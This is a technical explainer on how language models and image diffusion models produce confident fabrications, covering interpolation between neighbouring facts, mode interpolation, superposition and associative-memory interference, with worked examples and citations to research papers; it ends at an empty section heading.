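# How interpolation between nearby training examples produces confident fabrications

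## What it means to say that a model blends neighbouring facts

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce statements that are specific, plausible and false. Researchers mostly call these hallucinations, though fabrication is a plainer word. Some prefer confabulation but disagree on its meaning. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* uses it for answers that change arbitrarily from one attempt to the next, while *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves it for errors that recur however the question is phrased. One common explanation of fabrications is that facts share storage inside the model, so a weakly learned fact comes out as a blend of similar or more common ones. This blending is usually called interpolation, a term that is much less precise than it sounds.

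In a small example from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three models for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None of the models searched the web. ChatGPT answered "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2002). DeepSeek answered "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005). Llama answered "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning" (Carnegie Mellon, 2001).

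These wrong answers resemble real facts about Kalai. Kalai has worked on boosting (improving the accuracy of a weak learning procedure) and on online algorithms, which make decisions as the data arrive. ML Anthology, an index of machine-learning papers, lists "Efficient Algorithms for Universal Portfolios" and "Efficient Algorithms for Online Decision Problems" under Kalai's name, and Llama's invented title opens with the same three words. In March 2003 Princeton University (2003) announced a talk on online problems and boosting by "Adam Kalai, from MIT", and MIT is where Llama placed the dissertation. These matches don't show that Llama combined real facts about Kalai. Many computer science titles begin with "Efficient Algorithms for", and many computer scientists have an MIT doctorate, so a guess that drew on nothing about Kalai could look the same.

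Rarity alone may not explain the case either. Facts that appear only once in the training text lead to errors for purely statistical reasons, but publications usually appear more than once, on home pages, in CVs and in other people's references. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) note that models have nonetheless been notorious for inventing publications, and suggest that poor internal representation could be to blame.

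### From training text to an answer

A language model learns by predicting text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the probability of a whole passage is the product of these:

$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n) = \prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Training adjusts the model's billions of weights to lower the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This penalty is small when $p is high and grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. It favours true statements only to the extent that the training text is true. A model's parametric knowledge is the set of facts it can produce from its weights after training, without looking anything up.

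When a question comes in, the model converts it, layer by layer, into lists of numbers. The list at the position where the answer has to begin is the internal vector $h$ that counts here. The model also holds a vector $U_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, set out the last step: multiply the two vectors together to get a score for each token, then turn the scores into probabilities. The score is the logit, and the conversion is the softmax:

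$$z_v = U_v \cdot h, \qquad p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_w e^{z_w}}$$

Three tokens with logits 5, 4 and 1 get probabilities of about 72, 27 and 1 per cent. The probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, so there is always a next token to choose, even when the model has learned nothing useful about the question. "I don't know" is also a string of tokens, and its probability is computed in the same way. Producing it, or otherwise declining to answer, is called abstention.

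A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 30 per cent of the answers it gives a 30 per cent probability are correct. A calibrated model can still fabricate, because it may print its best candidate for a dissertation title even when that candidate has a probability of only 30 per cent. Such answers would be wrong about seven times in ten.

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, $\cos(a,b) = a \cdot b / (|a||b|)$, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. The overlap between two people, or any two subjects of a question, is the cosine of their internal vectors. Suppose that questions about two computer scientists produce the vectors $h$ and $h'$. The logit of a token $v$ then differs between the two questions by $U_v \cdot (h - h')$. If the vectors nearly coincide,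 this difference is small for every token, so tokens that score well after one question also score well after the other. To give the two people different dissertations, training has to move their vectors apart in a direction that separates the two titles. A neighbour is a person or fact whose vector lies close to that of the person or fact in the question.

### The blurry JPEG

The popular version of the idea comes from a *New Yorker* essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (Chiang, 2023), which opens with a photocopier error. In 2013 workers at a German construction company noticed that their Xerox machine had altered a floor plan. The original labelled three rooms as 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, but the copy labelled all three as 14.13. To save space, the machine stored a single image for patches that looked alike, and its software had classed the three labels as alike. Because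 the wrong labels were sharp, the error was harder to notice than the blur of an ordinary bad copy.

Chiang then imagines compressing all the text on the web to one per cent of its original size. The exact words would be lost, and a program would have to reconstruct them from statistical regularities. On this view, hallucinations are compression artifacts and therefore unsurprising. Chiang calls the reconstruction technique interpolation. An image program fills in a missing pixel by averaging the pixels around it, and he argues that ChatGPT does something similar when it describes losing a sock in the dryer in the style of the Declaration of Independence.

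The comparison caught on, and Willison (2023) linked to it the same day, summing up the mechanism as "grammatically correct interpolation". The blogger Domenic thought it "wrong and misleading". Chiang himself said the analogy would stop applying once models wrote text as good as the text they learned from, good enough to train new models on. Developers now train models on the output of other models, so by that test the analogy is out of date. But the test concerns the general quality of the prose, and a model can write prose good enough for training and still get a dissertation title wrong.

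A more serious difficulty is that the photocopier and the image program that fills in a lost pixel work differently. The photocopier printed one room's number on another room. It never printed 17.55, the average of the three numbers. The image program computes an average, and the result may be a shade that was nowhere in the original. Someone who says that a language model "interpolates between facts" could mean either of these, or something else.

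### Four things the claim can mean

In the literal sense, blending means averaging, so the model's output lies between the correct outputs for neighbouring cases, as the restored pixel does. Image generators can do this because any shade between two shades is a valid output, and in that setting it is called mode interpolation. Averaging is harder with text, which is made of discrete words. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes experiments that fed language models inputs lying between the vectors of two words. The models treated these inputs as meaningful, though not in the way human intuition would suggest; as the paper remarks, there is no such thing as "apple-bananas".

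The model has to output a whole token, which can completely hide an average. Suppose there are two authors and three possible opening words for a title, with invented numbers. The first author's vector gives a logit of 6 to the real opening of that author's title, 0 to the opening of the other's, and 4 to "Efficient", which would suit either. The second author's vector swaps the 6 and the 0. Because logits are linear in $h$, a vector halfway between the two gives 3, 3 and 4, which the softmax turns into 21, 21 and 58 per cent. The most likely output is therefore the bland word that fits both neighbours, and the reader sees no sign of averaging. The averaging might be visible only in numbers, such as years.

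In substitution, the model gives a neighbour's answer whole. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) offers a hypothesis about how training could cause one type of hallucination in this way. Training could raise the model's confidence in an answer that belongs to a different training question, both because the model learns that answer with its own question and because the two question-answer pairs are similar. Bhatia and colleagues observed a related error in a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B. The prompt contained the word "bank" with "river" to settle its meaning, and the early layers did lean towards rivers, but in later layers the internal vector moved towards finance and the model gave the financial continuation. This example involves a word sense rather than a fact about a person. Finance may also simply be the more common sense, in which case frequency could have contributed as much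 as similarity.

In recombination, a model builds an answer from parts of different facts. The clearest model of this comes from associative memories, which store patterns as low points in an energy landscape and recall one by moving downhill from a cue. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes how two or more stored patterns can interfere and create an extra low point that nobody stored. This point lies near the real patterns and can look like a meaningful combination of them, and the paper calls it the memory-system analogue of a hallucination. The analogy is inexact because a chatbot has no explicit energy function or known list of stored facts. But language models can easily produce the same result because they write one token at a time. Once a model has written "Efficient Algorithms for", those words become part of its input, and the next word can come from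 any title that begins that way.

A default guess is an answer that is common for a type of question, whoever the question is about, so it doesn't depend on a neighbouring fact. A model asked for Kalai's dissertation title can produce one that is typical of machine learning dissertations. Removing everyone who resembles Kalai from the training text would not change the guess, as long as the overall mix of titles stayed the same. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for, and ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". These are four technical words with the right initials, and it is hard to identify a neighbouring fact that they might be a corruption of.

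Existing terms do not match these distinctions exactly. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025), for example, lists "amalgamated hallucinations" as a kind of error and "knowledge overshadowing" as a cause. It is more useful to compare what each mechanism predicts.

| Mechanism | What the wrong answer looks like | What should change it |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | A value between the neighbours' values, such as a year between their years | Altering a neighbour's value |
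| Substitution | The correct answer to a question about someone else | Removing that neighbour, or reducing the overlap with it |
| Recombination | Parts that are each true of something, in a whole that is true of nothing | Removing one source, which should replace one part |
| Default guess | A common answer that recurs for people who have nothing to do with each other | Shifting how common the answers are overall |

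The first three kinds of error depend on neighbouring facts, so they should become more frequent as overlap rises. Default guesses should not be affected by overlap. A single wrong answer rarely shows which kind of error it is, because a neighbour's answer may also be the most common answer, and stock phrases are by definition parts of many real titles. Llama's title, for example, could be a recombination or a default guess. One could test this by asking the same model for the dissertation titles of a hundred unrelated computer scientists, plus a few who do not exist, and counting how often "Efficient Algorithms for" appears.

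### Does anything lie "between" in high dimensions?

*Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) raises a geometrical objection to the idea that models interpolate. It uses the standard definition, under which a model interpolates if the new case falls inside the convex hull of the training cases, the smallest convex shape that contains them all. This condition is easy to satisfy in two dimensions but almost never met in many dimensions. The paper cites a theorem for points spread evenly through a ball in $d$ dimensions. As $d$ grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the hull goes to 0 unless the number of training points exceeds roughly $2^{d/2}/d$. That is about 11 trillion points for 100 dimensions, and the internal vectors of large language models have thousands of dimensions.

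Balestriero and colleagues tested whether a trained image network arranges images so that new ones fall inside the hull. The network's internal vectors have 512 numbers. When they kept only 10 of these, at least 90 per cent of new images fell inside the hull on each of three datasets. When they kept 30, the share was 14 per cent on one dataset and 1 per cent or less on the other two. If interpolation means being inside the hull, networks hardly ever interpolate. *How Large Language Models (LLMs) Extrapolate* (2025) applies this argument to chatbots and attributes the realigned details in their speech to extrapolation, but other people use "interpolation" for more or less the same thing.

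Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that the internal vectors of small image classifiers can be compressed from 128 numbers to 8 or even 4 without losing accuracy, and that nearly all new images fall inside the hull in the compressed space. Balestriero and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They showed that even data on a curved line, which has only one dimension of its own, can wind through so many other dimensions that new points miss the hull. They also warned that compression can make points look surrounded when they are not. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, thinks both sides are probably right, since a new case can be outside the hull and still lie between known cases along the curved surface that the data occupy.

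Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the nearest training example predicts whether the network classifies a new image correctly better than being inside the hull does. After accounting for distance, being inside the hull was an unreliable predictor. Closeness also correlated with accuracy in the original 128 dimensions, so the finding does not depend on compression.

To explain fabrications, Kalai's vector only has to be close, in this sense, to some other people's vectors, near enough for their answers to score well. It does not have to sit inside a shape formed by those vectors. High dimension makes such closeness easier to detect. Two random vectors with 4,096 numbers each typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in size, so an overlap of 0.6 between two people would be very unlikely to arise by chance if their vectors were random. But vectors in trained models often share a common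 direction, which raises every cosine, so the overlap between two people has to be compared with the overlap between unrelated pairs in the same layer of the same model. Bonnasse-Gahot's networks sorted handwritten digits and small photographs into ten classes, a task where being near a training example usually helps because the neighbour tends to belong to the same class. It rarely helps with dissertation titles, because the neighbour's answer is nearly always wrong.

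## Blending measured directly in image generators

A language model that averaged two facts would still have to print whole words, so the average would be hard to see. Image generators can output values in between. In a toy version that produces single numbers, researchers can count how many outputs fall between the correct ones. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* and found some outputs there. They call this mode interpolation, because the outputs fall between two modes, which are peaks in the data distribution where real examples cluster. Their toy experiments are the clearest case of a neural network fabricating by literal averaging, but the evidence is weaker for realistic images.

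### From noise to a picture

The experiments use diffusion models, the kind of program behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. For training, software adds random noise to real images in many small steps, often 1,000, until only noise remains. A neural network learns to predict the noise in an image at any step. To make a new image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes some of the noise the network predicts. One common procedure, DDPM, also adds a little fresh noise at each step, while a faster one, DDIM, adds none, so the starting noise determines the result.

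Predicting the noise amounts to estimating the score function, which is unrelated to the scores that a language model gives to tokens. If $p(x)$ is the probability density of the noisy data at $x$, the score is

$$s(x) = \nabla_x \log p(x)$$

This vector points in the direction in which $\log p$ rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase. Following it moves a sample towards regions where data are more common.

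Aithal and colleagues define a fabrication as a sample $x$ whose true density $q(x)$ is zero or vanishingly small. An invented hand therefore doesn't count as a fabrication if it could have come from the same source as the training images. In mode interpolation, the fabrication equals $\theta x + (1-\theta)y$ for two valid samples $x$ and $y$ and some $\theta$ between 0 and 1.

### Numbers between the peaks

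In the simplest experiment, Aithal and colleagues trained a DDPM on 50,000 numbers clustered around 1, 2 and 3, then drew 100 million samples from it. Each cluster had a standard deviation of 0.05, so a value of 1.5 is ten standard deviations from the nearest cluster center and practically never occurs in such data. Some samples landed in the gaps between clusters, where there was no training data, with fewer samples further from the cluster centers.

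The researchers then moved the third peak from 3 to 4. Far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. More training data and more denoising steps also lowered the rate.

Next they arranged 25 clusters in a square grid and trained on 100,000 points. Samples appeared between adjacent clusters. When they rotated the grid into a diamond, no samples appeared on the horizontal lines between clusters. Clusters side by side in the diamond are diagonal neighbours in the original grid, about 1.4 times as far apart as adjacent ones. So blending depended on distance and occurred only between the nearest clusters.

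### Why a smooth network fills the gaps

The cause that Aithal and colleagues propose is that the true score jumps between peaks and a network can only draw a smooth version of the jump. For two equal peaks with standard deviation $\sigma$, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{m(x) - x}{\sigma^2}$$

where $m(x)$ is the average of the two peak positions, weighted by how likely $x$ is to have come from each. With peaks at 1 and 2 and $\sigma = 0.05$, the score goes from about −190 at 1.49 to about +190 at 1.51. The true score thus pushes a sample hard to one side or the other almost everywhere in the gap. A network that spreads this change over a wider band gives only a weak push near the middle, and the denoising steps may run out before the sample reaches a peak.

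The learned score did have this smoother shape, particularly in the last 20 or so steps. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact score, which they could calculate because they had designed the data, the samples between peaks disappeared.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, tested the cause by changing the smoothness on purpose. A stronger penalty on large network weights made the learned score smoother and produced more fabrications, and so did a smaller training set. They also derived a minimum for the density that the model gives to a point at distance $\delta$ from the data:

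$$p_\theta(x) \ge C \exp\left(-S\delta - \tfrac{L}{2}\delta^2\right)$$

$C$ is the lowest density at the edge of the data region, $S$ is the largest size of the score, and $L$ is the fastest rate at which the score can change. The minimum falls quickly with distance, but it is higher when the score is smoother, because $L$ is then smaller. Because it is only a minimum, it can't be used to predict how many fabrications a model will produce.

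The same team added a training penalty for excessive smoothness, which cut fabrications by up to about 25 per cent. *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models* (2025) also tries to sharpen the score between peaks. A cut of a quarter is modest if smoothness is the only cause of fabrications, but the penalty may not have restored the full sharpness. On hand images, errors in the score accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in fabrications.

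Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) pose a more direct challenge in *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*. They proved that interpolation can arise even with the exact score, assuming the peaks are well separated. Late in sampling, a sample approaches the line between its two nearest peaks and then moves along it. Samples move away from the midpoint, but one that arrives very close to it moves too slowly to reach a peak before sampling ends. Unlike DDIM, DDPM adds fresh noise during sampling, which helps move such samples away from the midpoint.

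This also helps explain why only nearest peaks blend. In a square grid, the midpoint of a diagonal is equally close to all four corners of the square, so the two ends of the diagonal are never clearly the two nearest peaks.

Ashiq and colleagues tested a trained network and found that DDIM fabricated more often than DDPM at every number of steps they tried. Using a few DDPM steps near the end lowered the rate. It is less clear that their proof undermines the smoothing explanation. They note that both procedures give the same distribution when the score is exact, which has almost nothing between the peaks. Samples stuck there must therefore be extremely rare unless something else, such as a smoothed score, sends more samples to the midpoint or makes it harder for them to leave.

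Removing all smoothness would prevent an image generator from making new images. The exact score in the toy experiments came from a known distribution, but for real images developers have only a finite training set. Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, point out that a model with the exact score of such a set can only reproduce its training images. Chen (2025), in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models*, treats the same smoothing as a possible source of creativity. Whether an in-between output counts as new or as false depends on whether the space between the examples contains anything valid. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) also notes that some interpolations are harmless.

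### Two squares and six fingers

Aithal and colleagues next used small black-and-white images with three columns, one each for a triangle, a square and a pentagon. Each shape appeared with probability one half and never more than once. After training on 5,000 of these images, the model produced two shapes of the same kind in about 5 per cent of its own images.

The model drew two complete squares, whereas averaging the pixels of an image with a square at the top and an image with a square at the bottom would produce two half-bright squares. Aithal and colleagues concluded that the interpolation happens in the network's internal vectors. In a two-dimensional t-SNE plot of these vectors, images with two squares lay between images with one square at the top and images with one at the bottom. However, t-SNE keeps close points together and distorts larger distances, so a position between two groups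 on the plot is weak evidence about the network itself. Judged by the output alone, two sharp squares look more like recombination than interpolation.

Averaging finger counts also can't explain the errors in the hand images. Aithal and colleagues trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a plain white background. Every real hand in the set had five fingers, but some of the generated hands had missing fingers or between six and eight. If interpolation is responsible, it must be combining finger positions from different poses. The researchers inferred this from the similarity to the two squares and did not trace it inside the network.

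Kamb and Ganguli offer a competing explanation for wrong limb counts. They studied small networks that compute each pixel's change from a limited patch around it, and derived a formula with one adjustable setting that predicts a trained network's output image by image, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.95 on four datasets. According to the formula, new images are mosaics of patches from different training images. Wrong limb counts arise late in generation, when the patches that determine each pixel are too small to keep distant parts consistent. The formula was less accurate, with a median $r^2$ of about 0.77, for networks that also have attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image.

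Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Text Hallucination of Diffusion Models via Local Generation Bias*, found something similar with images of four handwritten digits, where the top two always had the same sum as the bottom two. They trained on 470 of the 670 valid combinations. Their networks quickly learned to draw clear digits but at first mostly broke the rule. Later the better of two networks followed it about 90 per cent of the time, almost entirely by repeating combinations from the training set; fewer than 0.5 per cent of outputs were valid and new. For most of the failures, each digit depended mainly on its own corner of the image. The networks drew the individual digits correctly but put them in combinations that broke the rule, without averaging any digits.

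Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Counting Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, found that increasing the denoising steps from 25 to 100 reduced counting errors in simple synthetic images but often did not for real hands. Mode interpolation is well established for separated clusters of points, but it is just one plausible contributor to extra fingers, and recombination of local parts explains them at least as well.

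### Detecting a blend while it forms

At any step, the program can calculate the finished image that it would reach by removing all the predicted noise at once. Aithal and colleagues noticed that this forecast settles down for valid samples but keeps changing for samples caught between peaks. They turned this into a test by computing the variance $V$ of the forecast over a chosen stretch of $n$ steps:

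$$V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}(f_t - \bar{f})^2$$

Here $f_t$ is the forecast at step $t$, and $\bar{f}$ is the average forecast over the stretch.

The program discards any sample whose variance is above a chosen threshold. On the artificial datasets, this removed at least 95 per cent of fabrications and kept about 96 per cent of valid samples, but it did considerably worse on images of hands.

| Data | Fabrications removed | Valid samples kept |
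|---|---|---|
| Three peaks on a line | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 peaks | 96% | 95% |
| Triangles, squares and pentagons | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

How useful the test is depends on how common fabrications are. If 50 of 1,000 shape images were wrong, the test would leave two or three wrong images among roughly 900, but it would discard about as many good images as bad. The labelled hand images included 88 correct hands and 40 wrong ones. Filtering them at the rates in the table would reduce the share of wrong hands from 31 to about 10 per cent.

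The test also requires a good choice of steps. For the points on a line, Aithal and colleagues used the last 15 steps, but for the shapes they used steps 850 to 700, counting down from 1,000, because those images settle much earlier. In *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026) retested it on 128 generated hands, using the range of steps that worked best for it. The test separated good hands from bad ones well, but they got better results by measuring how many independent directions the model allows an image to vary in. They regard mode interpolation as a partial explanation. Interpolation should make the model's forecast unstable, but other kinds of failure could do so too.

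Filtering matters more when developers train models on the output of earlier models. Aithal and colleagues did this repeatedly with the grid, and by the twentieth generation the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Removing high-variance samples before each round of training slowed the deterioration.

### What carries over to text

A language model can't output a blend of two words, but it could average the vectors it uses to produce them. The most direct test is in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, where the experimenters fed Llama 3 a mixture of the vectors for "apples" and "bananas" and asked whether the fruit was red. As they shifted the mixture from apples to bananas, the model's answer changed smoothly from "yes" to "no". When they asked for the most common colour, Llama 3 and several other models answered "green" for intermediate mixtures, although they answered "red"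 for pure apples and "yellow" for pure bananas.

Averaging the inputs produced "green", an answer that neither neighbour produces alone. But apples and unripe bananas can both be green, so the model may have chosen a word that suits both, like the bland title opening chosen in the invented example of two authors. The experimenters also made the mixture by hand, so their result shows what a model does with an in-between vector, but not whether a poorly learned name ever produces one.

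Some language models also use diffusion. They start from a row of blanks and can fill in several at once, which is faster than writing one word at a time. In *ParallelBench*, Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025) show how this can go wrong with a prompt that either "New York" or "Mexico City" would complete. If both are equally likely, "New" and "Mexico" each have a probability of one half for the first blank, as do "York" and "City" for the second. Choosing the words independently gives "New City" a quarter of the time and "Mexico York" another quarter, so half the answers are wrong even though each word's probability is correct. *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) has a similar example, in which "Harry Potter" and "Star Wars" become "Harry Wars".

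These errors are recombinations, and they can occur without averaging vectors or smoothing a score. Filling the blanks one at a time prevents them, because choosing "New" then rules out "City". Chatbots that write word by word therefore avoid this error, though they can still choose a wrong first word and continue from it. For diffusion language models, *DynHD* (2026) looks for fabrications in how uncertainty changes over the denoising steps, much as the variance test does for images.

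In the image experiments, blending increased when peaks were close together and when training data were scarce. If something similar happens with facts in ordinary language models, errors should be most common for rarely mentioned people whose internal vectors lie close to those of others. Whether it does depends on how a model stores facts and on whether learning one fact disturbs the vectors that hold another.

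## How facts stored in shared weights leak into one another

A language model stores what it learns about one person in weights that it also uses for everyone else. The simplest mathematical model of this kind of storage is the associative memory, which dates from the early 1970s. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) uses it to calculate how many facts can be stored in a small transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots.

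Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, which is its internal vector, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$, which scores that answer. Both contain $d$ numbers. To store one fact, the memory multiplies every number in the answer's vector by every number in the subject's key, which gives a square table with $d$ rows and $d$ columns. It then adds up the tables for all the facts:

$$W = \sum_x \alpha_x \, u_{f(x)} k_x^\top$$

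Here $f(x)$ is the correct answer for $x$, and $\alpha_x$ is how strongly training has stored the fact. Nichani and colleagues give every fact a strength of 1, but a lower number can stand for a rare fact. To answer a question about $x$, the memory multiplies $W$ by the key and compares the result with each output vector:

$$s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x = \sum_{x'} \alpha_{x'} \,(u_y \cdot u_{f(x')})\,(k_{x'} \cdot k_x)$$

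This becomes simpler if all the vectors have length 1 and the output vectors of different answers are at right angles. Every stored subject with answer $y$ then adds its strength, times its overlap with the subject in the question, to the score of $y$. Errors are possible only when keys overlap. If the keys were at right angles too, only the subject's own fact would count, and the correct answer would score highest however weakly training had stored it.

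### A rare fact with two strong neighbours

Suppose the memory stores a fact about an obscure person at a strength of 0.2. It also stores facts about two well-known neighbours at full strength, each with a different answer. Their overlaps with the obscure person are 0.71 and 0.40. The correct answer then scores 0.2, and the neighbours' answers score 0.71 and 0.40. If the logits are ten times the scores and these are the only candidate answers, the softmax gives the first neighbour's answer a probability of 95 per cent and the correct answer less than 1 per cent. The table compares this case with some variations.

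| Situation | Correct answer | First neighbour's answer | Second neighbour's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength 0.2, overlaps 0.71 and 0.40 | under 1% | 95% | 4% |
| Strength 0.2, no overlap | 79% | 11% | 11% |
| Strength 0.2, both overlaps 0.71 | under 1% | 50% | 50% |
| Strength 1, overlaps 0.71 and 0.40 | 95% | 5% | under 1% |

The memory assigns its top answer a probability of 95 per cent both when the fact is stored well and when the answer comes from a neighbouring fact. The probability depends on how far the top score is ahead of the others, and a neighbour's answer with no close competitor can lead by as much as the correct answer would. When two neighbours are equally close, the top probability drops to 50 per cent, but the correct answer is no more probable than before.

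The factor of ten is arbitrary, but without it the first neighbour's answer would get only 43 per cent. In a real model, training sets this scale, and the example can't show whether training sets it well. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) similarly attributes wrong answers to ordinary prompts to the relative strength of competing associations, not to rarity alone.

Small overlaps also add up. If ten stored subjects share an answer and each overlaps the obscure person by only 0.1, that answer scores 1, the highest score in the example. The score is high because the answer is common, and no single neighbour is responsible. The same sum can therefore produce a default guess or a substitution, which makes the two harder to tell apart than their definitions suggest.

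### More facts than dimensions

A model could avoid all leakage by keeping its keys at right angles, but a space with $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ such vectors. The number of vectors that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a network can represent far more items if their vectors overlap slightly, which is called superposition. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied what small networks do when they have more items to represent than dimensions.

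"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network with two dimensions for representing five features, or properties of the input. When the features were often active, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own direction. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, it represented all five, in directions spaced like the corners of a pentagon. Adjacent directions have a cosine similarity of about 0.31, so one active feature makes its neighbours look slightly active as well.

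Elhage and colleagues point out that a network can filter out small amounts of this interference. Filtering works as long as the true signal is larger than the leak, but in the example of the obscure person, removing every score below 0.5 would delete the truth and keep the first neighbour's answer. The researchers also say it is very unclear how much their results from toy models apply to real networks.

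Nichani and colleagues calculated that a memory with keys at right angles holds $d$ facts, while superposition, using random keys and output vectors, lets it hold about $d^2$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With 1,000 dimensions, that is an increase from a thousand facts to something approaching a million. Two random vectors typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and each additional fact usually disturbs a score by the product of two such overlaps, or about $1/d$. Because these disturbances have random signs, $N$ of them add up to about $\sqrt{N}/d$, which stays small until $N$ gets near $d^2$.

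This calculation holds only if every subject has its own answer. If many subjects share answers, as cities in the same country do, the capacity of this simple memory can fall back to about $d$.

Overlap doesn't harm facts stored at full strength when a model is below capacity. Nichani and colleagues proved that a one-layer transformer can answer every question correctly if its size grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. They also trained small transformers of many shapes and found that the number of facts each could recall with at least 99 per cent accuracy was proportional to its size.

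Real networks also have nonlinear layers, which can suppress leakage. In the version Nichani and colleagues built from such layers, each overlap is raised to a power before it enters the score. Cubing the overlaps in the example lowers the first neighbour's score from 0.71 to 0.36, still above the correct answer's 0.2. Raising them to the fifth power lowers it to 0.18, so the correct answer narrowly wins. A network can therefore recall a rare fact correctly despite close neighbours if it separates keys sharply enough.

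However, these calculations use random keys, whereas the internal vectors of similar people or places are themselves similar. This is usually useful, because what is true of one subject is often true of the other. *Attention Is Not Retention* (2026) reports a cosine of about 0.7 between two statements about French cities. In the neural memory it studied, recall collapsed after 20 to 75 facts, depending on how similar they were. The paper also cites language models' wrong answers that resemble the right ones as evidence that pretraining fails to separate facts. That argument is weaker, because a default guess can also resemble the right answer.

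Interference affects weights as well as vectors. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained small networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions. Some connections between features were useful, while others existed only because the features had to share dimensions. When they trained a second network from a different random start, the useful connections reappeared, but the accidental ones were unrelated to those in the first. Olah and colleagues describe these results as very preliminary. If the same holds for facts, fabrications caused by accidental overlap should differ between two training runs on the same text, while those caused by real similarity or by common answers should recur.

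### Guessing without any overlap

Nichani and colleagues also showed that a network can fabricate even when its subjects don't overlap. They analysed a simplified transformer, whose input vectors were all at right angles to one another, as it learned facts such as the capitals of countries. If there are many more subjects than types of question, the network goes through what they call a hallucination stage, in which it has learned which answers suit the question but ignores the subject. Asked for the capital of France, it gives the capital of a random country.

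In a test with 16 subjects, four types of question and up to eight possible answers to each type, the network's error stayed for a while at the level of a random guess among eight answers. The network later learned the individual facts. A more realistic version, with random vectors, went through a similar stage.

This is purely a default guess. If a rare fact appears too few times in training for the model to get past this stage, the model will produce a plausible, specific wrong answer without taking anything from a neighbouring fact. Fabrication therefore doesn't require overlap, and only experiments that vary overlap can provide evidence that it contributes.

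### Stable memories that nobody stored

The linear memory reads out an answer in one step, and for a one-word answer it can only pick an existing word. A memory with an energy landscape can instead settle on something new. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* gives an exact description of how this happens. Its energy function is

$$E(x) = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\epsilon + \sum_\mu \max\big(0,\ 1 - \tfrac{\beta}{2}\lVert x - \xi_\mu\rVert^2\big)\Big)$$

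where the $\xi_\mu$ are the stored patterns, $\beta$ controls how far each one reaches and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. A pattern has no influence beyond a distance of $\sqrt{2/\beta}$. Where the reach of several patterns overlaps, a new low point can form at exactly their average.

If two patterns sit on a line at 0 and 1, each with a reach of 0.8, only the first has any influence near 0, so 0 remains a low point, and so does 1. At 0.5 both contribute, and the sum inside the logarithm is 1.22, compared with 1 at either stored pattern, so the invented memory at 0.5 is a deeper low point than the two real ones. With a reach of 0.6 it still exists but is shallower, and with a reach below 0.5 it disappears.

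Older associative memories also produced false memories, but typically only when they stored more patterns than they had capacity for. The new kind of false memory can appear with only two stored patterns, even though both can still be retrieved perfectly. In one test, the researchers stored compressed versions of 40 small photographs and recovered all of them, along with many new images, some plausible and many blurry.

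It's doubtful whether this happens in a language model. With the more common energy function, in which every pattern has unlimited reach, a new low point forms only when the low points of real patterns merge, so the memory gains a false pattern only by losing true ones. This version most resembles a component of a language model, because its update rule has the same mathematical form as attention, the operation by which a transformer combines information from different parts of its input.

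### When new facts damage old ones

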